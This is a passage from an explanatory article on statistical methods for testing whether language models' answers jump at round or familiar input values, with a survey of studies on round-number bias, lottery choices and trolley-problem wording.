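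First-token scoring can also miss a real change. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was asked for a number from 1 to 30. A small edit to the model's internal activity changed its answer from 17 to 15, but the first token was still "1".

Ansari scored two spellings of each number, with and without a leading space, because many models treat them as different tokens. The method needs at most 200 short calculations for the numbers from 1 to 100. It also gives the total probability that the model answers with a valid number, which is important to check. One base model appeared to choose numbers more evenly than any other, but Ansari excluded it because it gave a bare number only 2.7% of the time.

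The computed probability of one model's favourite number was 57.9%, and the number made up 58.7% of 5,000 sampled answers. This was the only such comparison. The method leaves out unusual spellings and cannot handle long reasoning before the answer. When Ansari left one Qwen3 model's reasoning mode on, the probability of an immediate number was practically zero. So for most leading models, a tester has to sample answers instead.

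### Settings and scoring rules that create jumps

Testers often lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, to get more repeatable answers. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, and doing it is especially harmful in a sweep. Suppose a model takes a gamble 47% of the time when the probability of winning is 48%, and 53% of the time when it is 52%, with a smooth rise in between. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the recorded rate will jump from 0% to 100% near a probability of 50%, mostly because of the temperature setting.

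Near-ties also make zero-temperature results fragile. Ansari ran the same models on two machines with slightly different arithmetic, and the most likely answer matched in 117 of 125 cases. In some of the other eight, a tiny rounding difference reversed the order of two almost equal probabilities and changed the answer completely.

Strict scoring can produce a similar effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers a test that counts an answer as correct only if all its parts are correct. If each of ten independent parts is right 90% of the time, the whole answer is right 35% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each part to 95% raises that to 60%. A tester should therefore score the parts separately and combine the scores later, if at all.

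Refusals and evasive answers need their own category. In a hypothetical example, 200 answers at 49% include 100 gambles, 60 sure plans and 40 refusals, and 200 answers at 50% include 100 gambles, 20 sure plans and 80 refusals. The gamble's share of all answers is 50% in both cases, but its share of definite choices rises from 62.5% to 83%. Reporting both shares shows that only the numbers of refusals and sure plans changed.

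Refusal rates can depend heavily on wording. In Moon's study, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The measured rate also depends on how the tester classifies replies. On a random sample of 240 replies, a language-model grader agreed with Moon's checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a simpler text-matching program. Hand-labelling a few hundred replies, including some from every value in the sweep, is therefore a sensible check.

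### A curve with a spike and a step

The analysis needs a smooth curve for the model's ordinary response and extra terms for departures from it. The logistic curve is a common choice. It rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 and is a straight line in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate of taking the gamble. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 74% has log-odds of about 1.05.

A plain logistic curve assumes that a model becomes perfectly consistent as choices get easier, but real choosers sometimes give an odd answer even when the choice is easy. Psychologists allow for this with a lapse rate. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, included one in a model of how language models play three economic games, treating each lapse as a random choice with equal probability for every available action.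 To help estimate the lapse rate, they repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times.

With two options and a salient value s, the full model is

P(gamble at x) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × L(a + b(x − s) + c × spike + d × step),

where L is the logistic function, L(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Its parts are:

- ε is the lapse rate. At 0.10, the curve runs from 5% to 95% instead of from 0 to 100%.
- a sets the height of the smooth curve at the salient value, and b sets its slope.
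- The spike variable is 1 at the salient value and 0 everywhere else, so c measures the spike.
- The step variable is 0 below the salient value and 1 from there upwards, so d measures the step.

The spike term can match any result at the salient value, so the other values determine the rest of the curve. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (2022) describes a similar method for estimating how many workers would earn each salary if employers did not favour round numbers. The method fits a smooth curve with a separate term for each round number, then leaves those terms out of the prediction.

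Testers need to interpret the two jump terms, c and d, together. If a model follows the rule "gamble when the chance is more than 50%", its gambling rate jumps just above 50%, so the fit will give a positive d and an equally large negative c. A tester who looked only at c would report a downward spike at 50%, even though the rate there continues the curve from below 50%.

This model has five unknowns, so the sweep needs at least six values, and eleven would be much better. The lapse rate is hard to estimate unless the sweep reaches the flat parts of the curve. The rate may also differ between the top and bottom of the curve, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes a version of the model with a separate rate for each. In that paper's simulations, lapses became rarer as the stakes rose, so a lapse rate measured on a trivial question may be wrong for a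 question about lives.

A logistic curve can also fit well when the underlying response isn't smooth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a particular tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each tool from −3 to +3 by how much it would help. Among the 21 models they studied most closely, the rate of "yes" answers typically jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. A simple step predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve. In nine of the 21, the "yes" rate never reached 50%, but the fitted curve still gave a 50% crossing point. A tester should therefore plot the raw rates and check whether the spike and step terms improve predictions for wordings left out of the fit.

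### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a tester collects 200 answers at each of three stated probabilities. The tester assumes that the model never lapses, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stated probability | Risky choices out of 200 | Rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 92 | 46% | −0.16 |
| 50% | 148 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 52% | 108 | 54% | 0.16 |

The average log-odds at 48% and 52% is 0, so the neighbours predict a rate of 50% at the middle value. The observed rate is 74%, which is 1.05 higher in log-odds. For a single rate, the variance of the log-odds is approximately 1 divided by the number of risky choices plus 1 divided by the number of safe ones. Averaging the two neighbours divides the sum of their variances by four. The standard error of the gap is therefore

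√[1/148 + 1/52 + ¼(1/92 + 1/108 + 1/108 + 1/92)] = 0.19.

Dividing 1.05 by 0.19 gives a z of about 5.5. If the 600 answers were independent and the curve were smooth, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.67 to 1.42, which puts the odds of a risky choice at 50% at roughly two to four times the odds predicted from the neighbouring points.

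Now suppose the rates are 46%, 74% and 76%. These look like a step, but the formula still gives a gap. The neighbours' average log-odds is 0.50, which predicts a rate of 62%. The observed 74% is 0.55 higher in log-odds, with a z of 2.8. A tester who relied on this calculation alone would wrongly report a spike.

Comparing the middle value with each neighbour separately avoids the mistake. In the first set of results, the log-odds at 50% are 1.21 higher than at 48% (z = 5.6) and 0.89 higher than at 52% (z = 4.1), so the middle value stands out from both. In the second set, they are again 1.21 higher than at 48%, but 0.11 lower than at 52% (z = −0.5). The tester still needs more than these three values, with extra ones on both sides, to tell a step from a smooth curve that rises quickly and levels off.

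### Why repeated answers overstate certainty

The z of 5.5 treats the 200 answers at each value as independent. But suppose they came from four wordings, with 50 answers to each. The totals in this invented breakdown are the same as before.

| Wording | Risky at 48% | Risky at 50% | Risky at 52% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| B | 23 | 49 | 27 | 48 |
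| C | 23 | 25 | 27 | 0 |
| D | 23 | 24 | 27 | −2 |
| All | 92 | 148 | 108 | 24 |

Two wordings produce a large jump, and the other two produce none. More answers to the same prompts would confirm this but would be weak evidence about a fifth wording. To generalize beyond these four, the tester should treat each wording's gap as one observation. The gaps have a mean of 24 points and a standard deviation of 29, so the standard error is 29/√4, or about 14 points, and the mean is only 1.7 standard errors above zero. With four observations, chance alone would produce a mean at least that far from zero about one time in five.

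Using 20 wordings with ten answers to each would give the same number of answers. If the gaps varied just as much, the standard error would fall to 6.5 points, and the mean would be 3.7 standard errors above zero. Adding wordings is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones.

Miller makes the same point about ordinary benchmarks, where questions often come in related groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large after he accounted for the grouping. He also shows that repeating questions has diminishing returns. In an example with yes-or-no scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice removes a third of the variance, and asking four times removes half. Even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds, because the rest comes from differences between questions.

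Gaps in percentage points are convenient here because a wording with 50 risky answers out of 50 has infinite log-odds. A tester who fits the full curve can estimate its uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole wordings at random with replacement, refits the curve to their answers, and repeats this many times. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for analysing model tests, provides a version of this for simple averages. Even with a bootstrap, four wordings are too few to represent the range of possible wordings.

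### Many tests, placebo values and small jumps

Checking ten salient values in eight models takes 80 tests. If there are no real jumps and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about four tests will appear to find a jump. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%.

Holm's procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if there were no jump) from smallest to largest. With 80 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006. The next must be below 0.05/79, and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole set to at most 5%. The result from 20 wordings, with a p-value of about 0.0015, would not pass even if it were the smallest of the 80. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported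 jumps. It suits an exploratory search, after which the tester can check the promising values with new wordings.

The correction has to cover every test performed, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer statistically significant.

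Placebo values let the tester check a jump without relying on standard-error formulas. If a sweep has 40 placebo values and four of them show gaps as large as the one at 50%, gaps of that size are fairly common on this curve, whatever the p-value. But a placebo's neighbours must not include a salient value. If the tester compared 51% with 50% and 52%, a spike at 50% would produce a false dip at 51%.

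The plan should also define what will count as no jump. Otherwise, a tester might describe a weak test that found nothing as evidence of a smooth curve. Before grading the answers, Moon set a minimum size for a clear effect and a much smaller upper limit for a clear absence, and treated anything in between as undecided. Moon also kept a dated record of the plan and later changes, although the only evidence for most of the timing is Moon's own account.

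Small jumps take many more answers to detect than large ones. The next table shows how many answers are needed at each of the three values for an 80% chance of detecting a jump when the neighbours' rates are near 50%. The last column uses Holm's strictest cutoff for 80 tests. The figures assume independent answers, which is optimistic.

| Size of jump | One test | Smallest of 80 tests |
|---|---|---|
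| 20 points | 75 | 170 |
| 10 points | 300 | 680 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 17,000 |

Detecting a jump half as large requires four times the sample, and the same rule applies to the number of wordings. If the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 29 points, a single test needs about 66 wordings to detect an average jump of 10 points and 264 to detect one of 5.

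Miller's formula for comparing two models can help a tester plan a sweep if two input values take the place of the two models. In one of his examples, which has 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Regression discontinuity

Economists have studied jumps and spikes for decades, and two of their methods resemble a sweep. One is regression discontinuity, which estimates the effect of a policy that starts at a cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes a study of Head Start, an American programme for poor children. In 1965, the poorest 300 counties received help applying for its funds. Counties just above and just below the poverty cutoff were probably very similar, so researchers could attribute a sudden difference in child mortality at the cutoff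 to the help.

The main assumption of a regression discontinuity design is that without the policy, the outcome would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. A sweep makes the same assumption about the response curve, so testers can borrow economists' checks. They can vary how many neighbours they include to see whether the estimate changes, and they can look for jumps at false cutoffs. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) tests false cutoffs using elections in which an Islamic mayoral candidate wins or loses. At a winning margin of 1%, places on both sides of the false cutoff have an Islamic mayor, so the outcome should not jump. The test uses only places with an Islamic mayor to keep the real effect at zero from influencing the result. A test at a false cutoff in a sweep likewise needs to keep the effects of nearby salient values out of its estimate.

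The analogy with regression discontinuity works for steps but not for spikes. The method compares the curve just below the cutoff with the curve just above it. At a spike, those two levels are the same, so the standard estimate would be zero. The common "donut hole" check, which drops the observations closest to the cutoff, would remove the spike altogether. Measuring a spike therefore requires a separate term for it in the regression.

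In a policy study, the researcher also knows the rule that changes at the cutoff. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) applies regression discontinuity to language models in a case where the rule is known. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, adds entries to its vocabulary in order and stops at a fixed size. The paper compares pieces of text that just made the vocabulary with pieces that just missed it to estimate the effect of inclusion. Nobody knows of a similar rule by which a model retrieves at 50% and computes at 49%, so a sweep can measure the jump but doesn't identify its cause.

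In other ways, a sweep is much stronger than a policy study. A tester can give the same model the same wording at 49% and at 50%, whereas a county is either above the cutoff or below it, so nobody can observe it both with and without the help. Counties might also manipulate their figures to qualify, which seriously threatens policy studies. A sweep avoids this problem because the tester sets the values.

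Dube, Manning and Naidu (2018), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, ran an experiment on people that is very close to a sweep. They offered about 5,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, more work at a random price from 5 to 15 cents. If workers focus too much on the first digit, acceptance should jump at 10 cents. The analysis plan, written in advance, included a step at that price and a comparison of the change in acceptance from 9 to 10 cents with the average change over four nearby one-cent increases.

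They found no jump in the workers' response curve at round numbers, even though employers on the same site often set their prices at those numbers.

Their comparison with nearby changes would need adjusting for a spike. One of the four nearby changes is from 10 to 11 cents, where the curve would fall back. The calculation subtracts the average of these four changes, which the fall lowers, so a pure spike of 20 points would appear as 25.

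### Bunching

The other method, bunching, is used when unusually many people or firms are at a particular value, such as an income just below a tax threshold. Researchers fit a smooth curve to the counts outside a window around the threshold. They estimate the bunching as the difference between the actual counts inside the window and those the curve predicts.

One useful idea for a sweep is to move the threshold. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) examines a Chinese health insurance scheme that stopped reimbursing outpatient costs above 600 yuan a year in 2011 and above 800 yuan in 2012. The distribution of annual spending had a spike at 600 yuan in 2011 and at 800 in 2012. Members of another scheme, with much higher limits, showed no spike at either amount. The limit therefore explains the spikes much better than a general preference for those amounts.

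*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) uses similar reasoning for public contracts in Colombia, where the thresholds for tender rules change every January but round numbers of pesos do not. In the flood prompt, changing the number of people saved moves the break-even point but leaves 50% just as familiar. A jump that moves with the break-even point probably comes from weighing lives, but one that stays at 50% needs another explanation.

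Bunching methods study the values that people choose, so they suit heaping better than spikes in a response curve. In a sweep, the tester chooses how many prompts to run at 50%, so that number is not evidence about the model. People who bunch just below a threshold also leave a gap above it, and researchers can check whether the excess below roughly matches the gap. A spike in a response curve need not leave a gap, because extra risky choices at 50% do not reduce the number at 51%.

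Both methods depend on an unobservable curve. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) gives an example in which the usual smooth curve fits all the data outside the window perfectly but gives the wrong answer inside it. The problem is milder in a sweep, where the missing window can be as narrow as one value with measured neighbours on both sides. But nobody can observe what a model would do at 50% if that number were no more familiar than 49%, so the tester should try more than one smooth curve and place little trust in a jump that appears with only one.

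## Round numbers and probabilities: what has been found

Few published experiments resemble the sweeps described above. Most research on models and round numbers looks at the numbers that models give as answers, and much less looks at the numbers in their inputs. The closest thing to a published spike at round percentages is one graph from December 2024.

### A stock choice that peaked at multiples of ten

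Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from that period, which of two stocks it would invest in if one lost money a given percentage of the time. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 and plotted the probability that the model answered "A". The prompt gave no other facts about either stock.

The model's preference for a stock, plotted against the stock's loss rate, had prominent peaks at multiples of 10, which appeared to be higher than anything within ten points on either side. A sensible investor's preference should fall as the loss rate rises, either gradually or in one sharp drop, and never turn upwards. The round numbers were in the input and the model answered with a letter, so a habit of giving round numbers as answers cannot explain the peaks.

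The peaks are probably not due to chance. If the curve varied at random, its value at any given percentage would be higher than at both neighbouring percentages one time in three. This would happen at all nine multiples of ten from 10% to 90% about once in 20,000 cases. The researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the graph, and might have found peaks at numbers ending in 3 or 7 just as striking, but allowing for all ten final digits still leaves odds of about 1 in 2,000.

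The meaning of the peaks is much less clear. Shaikh and colleagues used one wording, always named stock A first, gave no numbers for the heights of the peaks and did not analyse placebo values. Wording mattered in a related test, where a model favoured a stock described as making a profit 70% of the time but avoided it when the prompt mentioned a loss 30% of the time. The second model in the sweep, GPT-4o, had a much smoother curve and preferred A at every loss rate above 0%.

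It is also unclear which stock was making the losses. The article's text names stock A, but the graph's caption refers to the prompt about stock B. The researchers expected the curve to fall, which fits losses on A. But they also took the model's preference for B at loss rates up to 20% as a sign that it understood such rates to be low, which fits losses on B. Round loss rates made the losing stock more attractive if that stock was A, but less attractive if it was B.

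There seems to be no published replication on a newer model, so the graph is best treated as a historical result about one model. A replication should vary the wording and option order, as any sweep should, and state the gains and losses so that the tester can work out what a sensible curve looks like. It should also let the model reason before answering, since GPT-4o-mini's probabilities are for an immediate reply.

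### Round numbers in grades and investment advice

In the same study, Shaikh and colleagues had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100, and the grades clustered at multiples of 5. The most common grade across their datasets and grading criteria was 65. This clustering, known as heaping, also occurs in newer models.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and asked them to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. The percentages had to add up to 100, but the prompt contained no request for round numbers. About 20% of the allocations would be multiples of 5 if the models had no preference for round numbers, but the actual share was between 89% and 100%. The requirement that the percentages add up to 100 slightly inflates this share, because if all but one of a client's allocations are multiples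 of 5, the last must be too.

When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100% to 96% for the older GPT-4o. The reason is unclear. Portfolios also became more diversified with web search, and splitting money into smaller amounts might encourage finer percentages, but GPT-4o's portfolios diversified the most and its rounding barely changed. The newer models may have copied the more exact style of the figures they found online.

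Round allocations do not show that the models retrieved standard portfolios, because rounding can be the last step of a calculation. A human adviser who calculates that a client should hold 37.4% in shares may well recommend 35%, because nobody knows the client's needs to a tenth of a percentage point. By the odds formula from the first section, if 95% of models that retrieve and 90% of models that compute would give round allocations, seeing them would move even odds only to about 1.06 to 1 in favour of retrieval.

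Ross and Lo's data show that round answers can depend systematically on the input. Without web search, GPT-4o's allocations were all multiples of 5, yet a simple statistical model could predict most of the variation in its allocations to shares from the client's profile (an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect prediction). The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the weight in that prediction. Ross and Lo object that good advice should also depend on age, income and how soon the client needs the money. The objection is serious, but it concerns how the answers changed with the inputs and would apply equally if GPT-4o had recommended an unrounded figure such as 37.4%.

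### What round answers can still reveal

Confidence ratings also show that answers heaped on a few numbers can carry information. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 68% of the time, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

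Even so, GPT-5.2's coarse ratings gave some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong. If a correct and a wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one would have the higher rating about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. Dai and Wang also tried irregular scales, such as 0 to 73, and the preference for round numbers persisted. These models therefore seem to favour round numbers even when they are not natural divisions of the scale.

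In Dai and Wang's tests, confidence ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100, after allowing for question difficulty. But Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that smaller scales made models' answers match percentages from the prompt much less often but increased their errors on probability problems with known solutions.

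Heaping is more informative when the tester knows the right answers. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that, in some initial tests, more than half of every model's wrong answers were multiples of 10 among the models shown, and for some models nearly all were. If errors were no more likely to fall on round numbers than on others, the share would be about 10%. The researchers attribute this to models falling back on round numbers when they are uncertain. To use this as a sign of guessing, a tester would also need to know how often the right answers were round. The method would not work for investment advice, because it has no answer key.

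Heaping can also distort a response curve. Suppose a model estimates a quantity perfectly but reports it to the nearest ten. As the true value rises from 40 to 60, the reported value will jump from 40 to 50 at about 45 and from 50 to 60 at about 55, and will be flat around 50. A tester would see steps between the round numbers, not peaks at the round numbers like those in the stock graph.

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gives a real example of how much coarse answers can hide. Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5 what share of their time a company's architects currently spent on innovation and asked it to increase that share, with the size of the increase given by one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". When the current share was 75%, the typical new share was 80% for all ten words. When the prompt gave no current share, each of the four weakest words led to 50% in all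 30 of its runs.

Tabach used both round and irregular starting values, reasoning that a model could not rely on memorised defaults at the irregular ones. But the irregular values were too far from the round ones to reveal a spike. The closest to 50% was 53%.

### Random numbers that models avoid

Many models avoid round numbers when asked for a random number. Ansari, whose enumeration method gives exact probabilities, measured this by dividing the total probability of a group of numbers by what it would be if all numbers were equally likely. A result of 1 means no preference, and 0 means the model never chooses from the group. The table gives the median results, leaving out the highest and lowest numbers in each range.

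| Range | Multiples of 10, base models | Multiples of 10, tuned models | Other multiples of 5, base models | Other multiples of 5, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 30 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

If probability were spread evenly from 1 to 100, the nine multiples of ten from 10 to 90 would receive 9% of it. The median base model gave them about 8.3%, and the median tuned model gave them less than 0.05%. The smaller ranges are weaker evidence because, excluding the upper limit, 1 to 20 contains only one multiple of ten and 1 to 30 contains only two. The medians cover 16 base and 33 tuned combinations of model and prompt format, which include the 15 matched pairs mentioned earlier.

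Some of this apparent avoidance arises because tuned models concentrate on a few favourites, leaving little probability for other numbers, but a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. In the range from 1 to 100, removing the excess on the median tuned model's favourites would leave about 16% of an even spread. If that remainder were spread evenly, multiples of ten would score about 0.16, but they scored 0.00. The other multiples of 5 did score 0.16, so at this range the evidence that models avoid multiples of ten is stronger than the evidence that they avoid all multiples of 5.

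Ansari found that base models already chose the highest and lowest numbers in each range only 30% to 60% as often as the numbers in between, on average, and that tuned models almost never chose them. Tuning therefore strengthened an existing avoidance of the ends of the range, but it seems to have created the avoidance of round numbers.

Human habits may explain some of this. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, argues that models asked for random numbers reproduce human biases from their training data. Ansari discusses a psychological theory that people avoid the ends of a range, but it does not cover round numbers. One model that Coronado-Blázquez tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning. In about a tenth of cases it considered a central value, usually 50 or 67 for the range from 1 to 100, and immediately rejected it, possibly because a number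 like 50 looks deliberate and someone trying to appear random would avoid it. This explanation fits the results, though written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of a model's choice.

Ansari could not test whether tuned models learned the habit from human examples, because the developers have not published their tuning data. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence comes from one prompt. The base models also received two worked examples before the question, whereas the tuned models received a chat message, so the change in format may account for some of the difference between them.

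The tuned models did not all have the same favourite. For the range 1 to 30, tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs and lowered it in five. In Qwen3-1.7B, the base model's favourite was 17, at 18%, but the tuned model almost always chose 15. The favourites also depended on the range. Among tuned models, the most common favourite was 14 for 1 to 20, 17 for 1 to 30 and 42 for 1 to 100.

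*When Every Choice Is Correct* found a similar dependence in Qwen3-4B. Among valid answers from 1 to 30, 17 had a probability of 79%, but when new wordings asked for a number from 1 to 40, only 2% of the sampled replies were 17. So the model did not give the same "random number" to every such request. Its choice might be tied to the familiar phrase "between 1 and 30", or it might change gradually with the upper limit. Ansari's upper limits were 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100, which cannot distinguish these explanations. Testing 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 could, because it would show whether the model treats 30 differently from nearby limits.

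Models can thus favour the number 50 in one task and avoid it in another. The random-number results also make it plausible that tuning could create spikes in a response curve, but showing that it does would require running the same sweep on matched base and tuned models.

### Choices between lotteries

Lotteries are well suited to testing for input spikes because the tester can change the stated probabilities while keeping the prizes fixed. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, choose between pairs of gambles that offered different chances of winning $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble was then paired with a new one whose probabilities were drawn at random. The researchers mapped the model's preferences from which gambles it kept most often over 3,000 rounds.

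They compared the map with two standard theories. In expected utility theory, a gamble's value is the sum of each prize's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose $0 is worth 0, $50 is worth 0.6 and $100 is worth 1. Moving ten percentage points of probability from $0 to $50 then adds 0.06, the same as moving six points from $0 to $100. This ten-to-six ratio is the same everywhere on the map, so gambles of equal value form straight, parallel lines.

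Prospect theory, a model of how people choose, overweights some probabilities and underweights others. The rate at which people trade one probability for another therefore varies across the indifference map, and its lines fan out. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma's map matched neither prospect theory nor expected utility theory.

This result does not show that Gemma retrieved its answers. The researchers compared the maps by eye and showed prospect theory with only one set of parameters, so another set might fit better. They also smoothed the map over a width of about nine percentage points, which would spread a spike at 50% across many nearby probabilities. Sharp changes at the edges, where a prize becomes certain or impossible, would be hard to interpret anyway, since people also give certainty special weight. The result does show that a tester should not assume either theory's curve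 when estimating how a model would respond without a jump.

Other studies of lotteries vary the prizes instead. In one series from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), the first option always offers a 30% chance of 40 and a 70% chance of 10, worth 19 on average. The second offers a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of a prize that rises in steps from 68 to 1,700. A model that maximises the average payoff should switch to the second option when the prize rises from 125 to 150, which raises that option's average payoff from 17 to 19.5. The switching point can help researchers estimate a model's attitude to risk. But the series uses the same round probabilities throughout, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a model treats 30% differently from 29% or 31%.

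Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. So no round number in these tests led a model to prefer a clearly inferior investment.

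All twelve also passed a test of continuity, but this test doesn't rule out spikes. One investment improves step by step while the other stays fixed, and the model passes if its preference switches from one to the other at some point. Suppose it prefers the fixed investment at the first two steps, the improving one at the third, the fixed one again at the fourth, and the improving one from then on. It still passes, despite a clear spike at the third step.

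Buchanan and Foster's other results make large spikes less likely. A smooth formula based on return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the seven open models' strength of preference, including 91% for Gemma-2-9B. That model's choices therefore look orderly when it chooses between returns and risks, but fit neither standard theory when it chooses between stated probabilities. Both findings can be true, since one study measured how much variation a formula explained and the other compared the shapes of maps. The model may also handle returns more consistently than probabilities.

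The next table compares how well the studies that varied a number in the prompt could detect an input spike.

| Study | Input that varied | Could it detect a spike at a round value? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | Loss rate, from 0 to 100% | Yes |
| Tabach | Current share of time, ten values | No, because it lacked close neighbours |
| Zhu and colleagues | Probabilities of three prizes | Only a wide one, because of the smoothing |
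| *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* | Size of one prize, in the series above | Not in the probabilities, which were fixed |
| Buchanan and Foster | Expected return and standard deviation | Possibly, at a return of 10% |

Buchanan and Foster's data may be the easiest place to look next. The returns in their study took every whole percentage from 2% to 18%, so a researcher could check whether the models valued a 10% return more or less than expected from the results at 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%. The same check isn't possible for the standard deviations, which were all multiples of 5. All twelve models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so even a clear spike at 10% would be evidence only about their immediate choices.

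## Moral dilemmas: famous names, standard wordings and numbers of lives

The trolley problem has two standard versions. In the switch version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people onto a side track with one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person to save five, but most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing.

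Both verdicts are so widely discussed that a model could have learned to pull and not to push without weighing anything. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) calls this contrast the clearest evidence that models reproduce the structure of familiar human judgment. But a model that gave some weight to lives and some to physical force in every case would show the same contrast. A tester can tell these explanations apart only by changing the dilemma's name, wording or numbers.

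### Naming a dilemma and describing it

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers to both dilemmas than GPT-4o, which replies without reasoning first. A utilitarian answer here means sacrificing one person to save five. Their switch prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The prompt didn't describe the tracks or the people, so the model had to supply those details from memory.

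*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment and then varied the wording, collecting 100 answers per wording from each of four OpenAI models. One new wording changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". Another described the scene in full instead of naming it, and a third kept the name but asked whether the action was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, meaning pull or push.

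| Model and dilemma | Named | Named, "No or Yes" | Described | Named, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, switch | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3, switch | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
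| o3, footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

Two of the changes are very large. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 14% of the time when the prompt only named the problem and 100% of the time when the prompt described it. On the footbridge problem, o3-mini's rate of yes answers rose from 2% to 71%. The famous name may trigger a stored response while the description makes the model work out an answer, but these results alone don't establish that.

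Himmelreich argues instead that GPT-4o was mostly refusing to answer, because "Should I pull the lever?" sounds like a request for personal advice and so triggered the model's safety training. The next table breaks down GPT-4o's 100 answers to each of four switch prompts, one of which appears only in his supplement.

| Switch prompt given to GPT-4o | Yes | No | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
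| Named, "Should I pull the lever?" | 14 | 17 | 69 |
| Named, "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 | 59 | 3 |
| Named, "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Described, "Should I pull the lever?" | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 14% and 100% "yes" is little evidence that the model had a stored verdict, because 69 answers were unclear and a habit of refusing would lower the "yes" rate whether or not a verdict was stored. The permissibility question also names the trolley problem, yet it got 99% "yes". A stored verdict attached to the name should have appeared in the answers to both questions. The full description is a familiar input too, since textbooks and encyclopaedias print much the same sentences. Himmelreich therefore compared two famous ways of posing the problem, without a matched neighbour for either.

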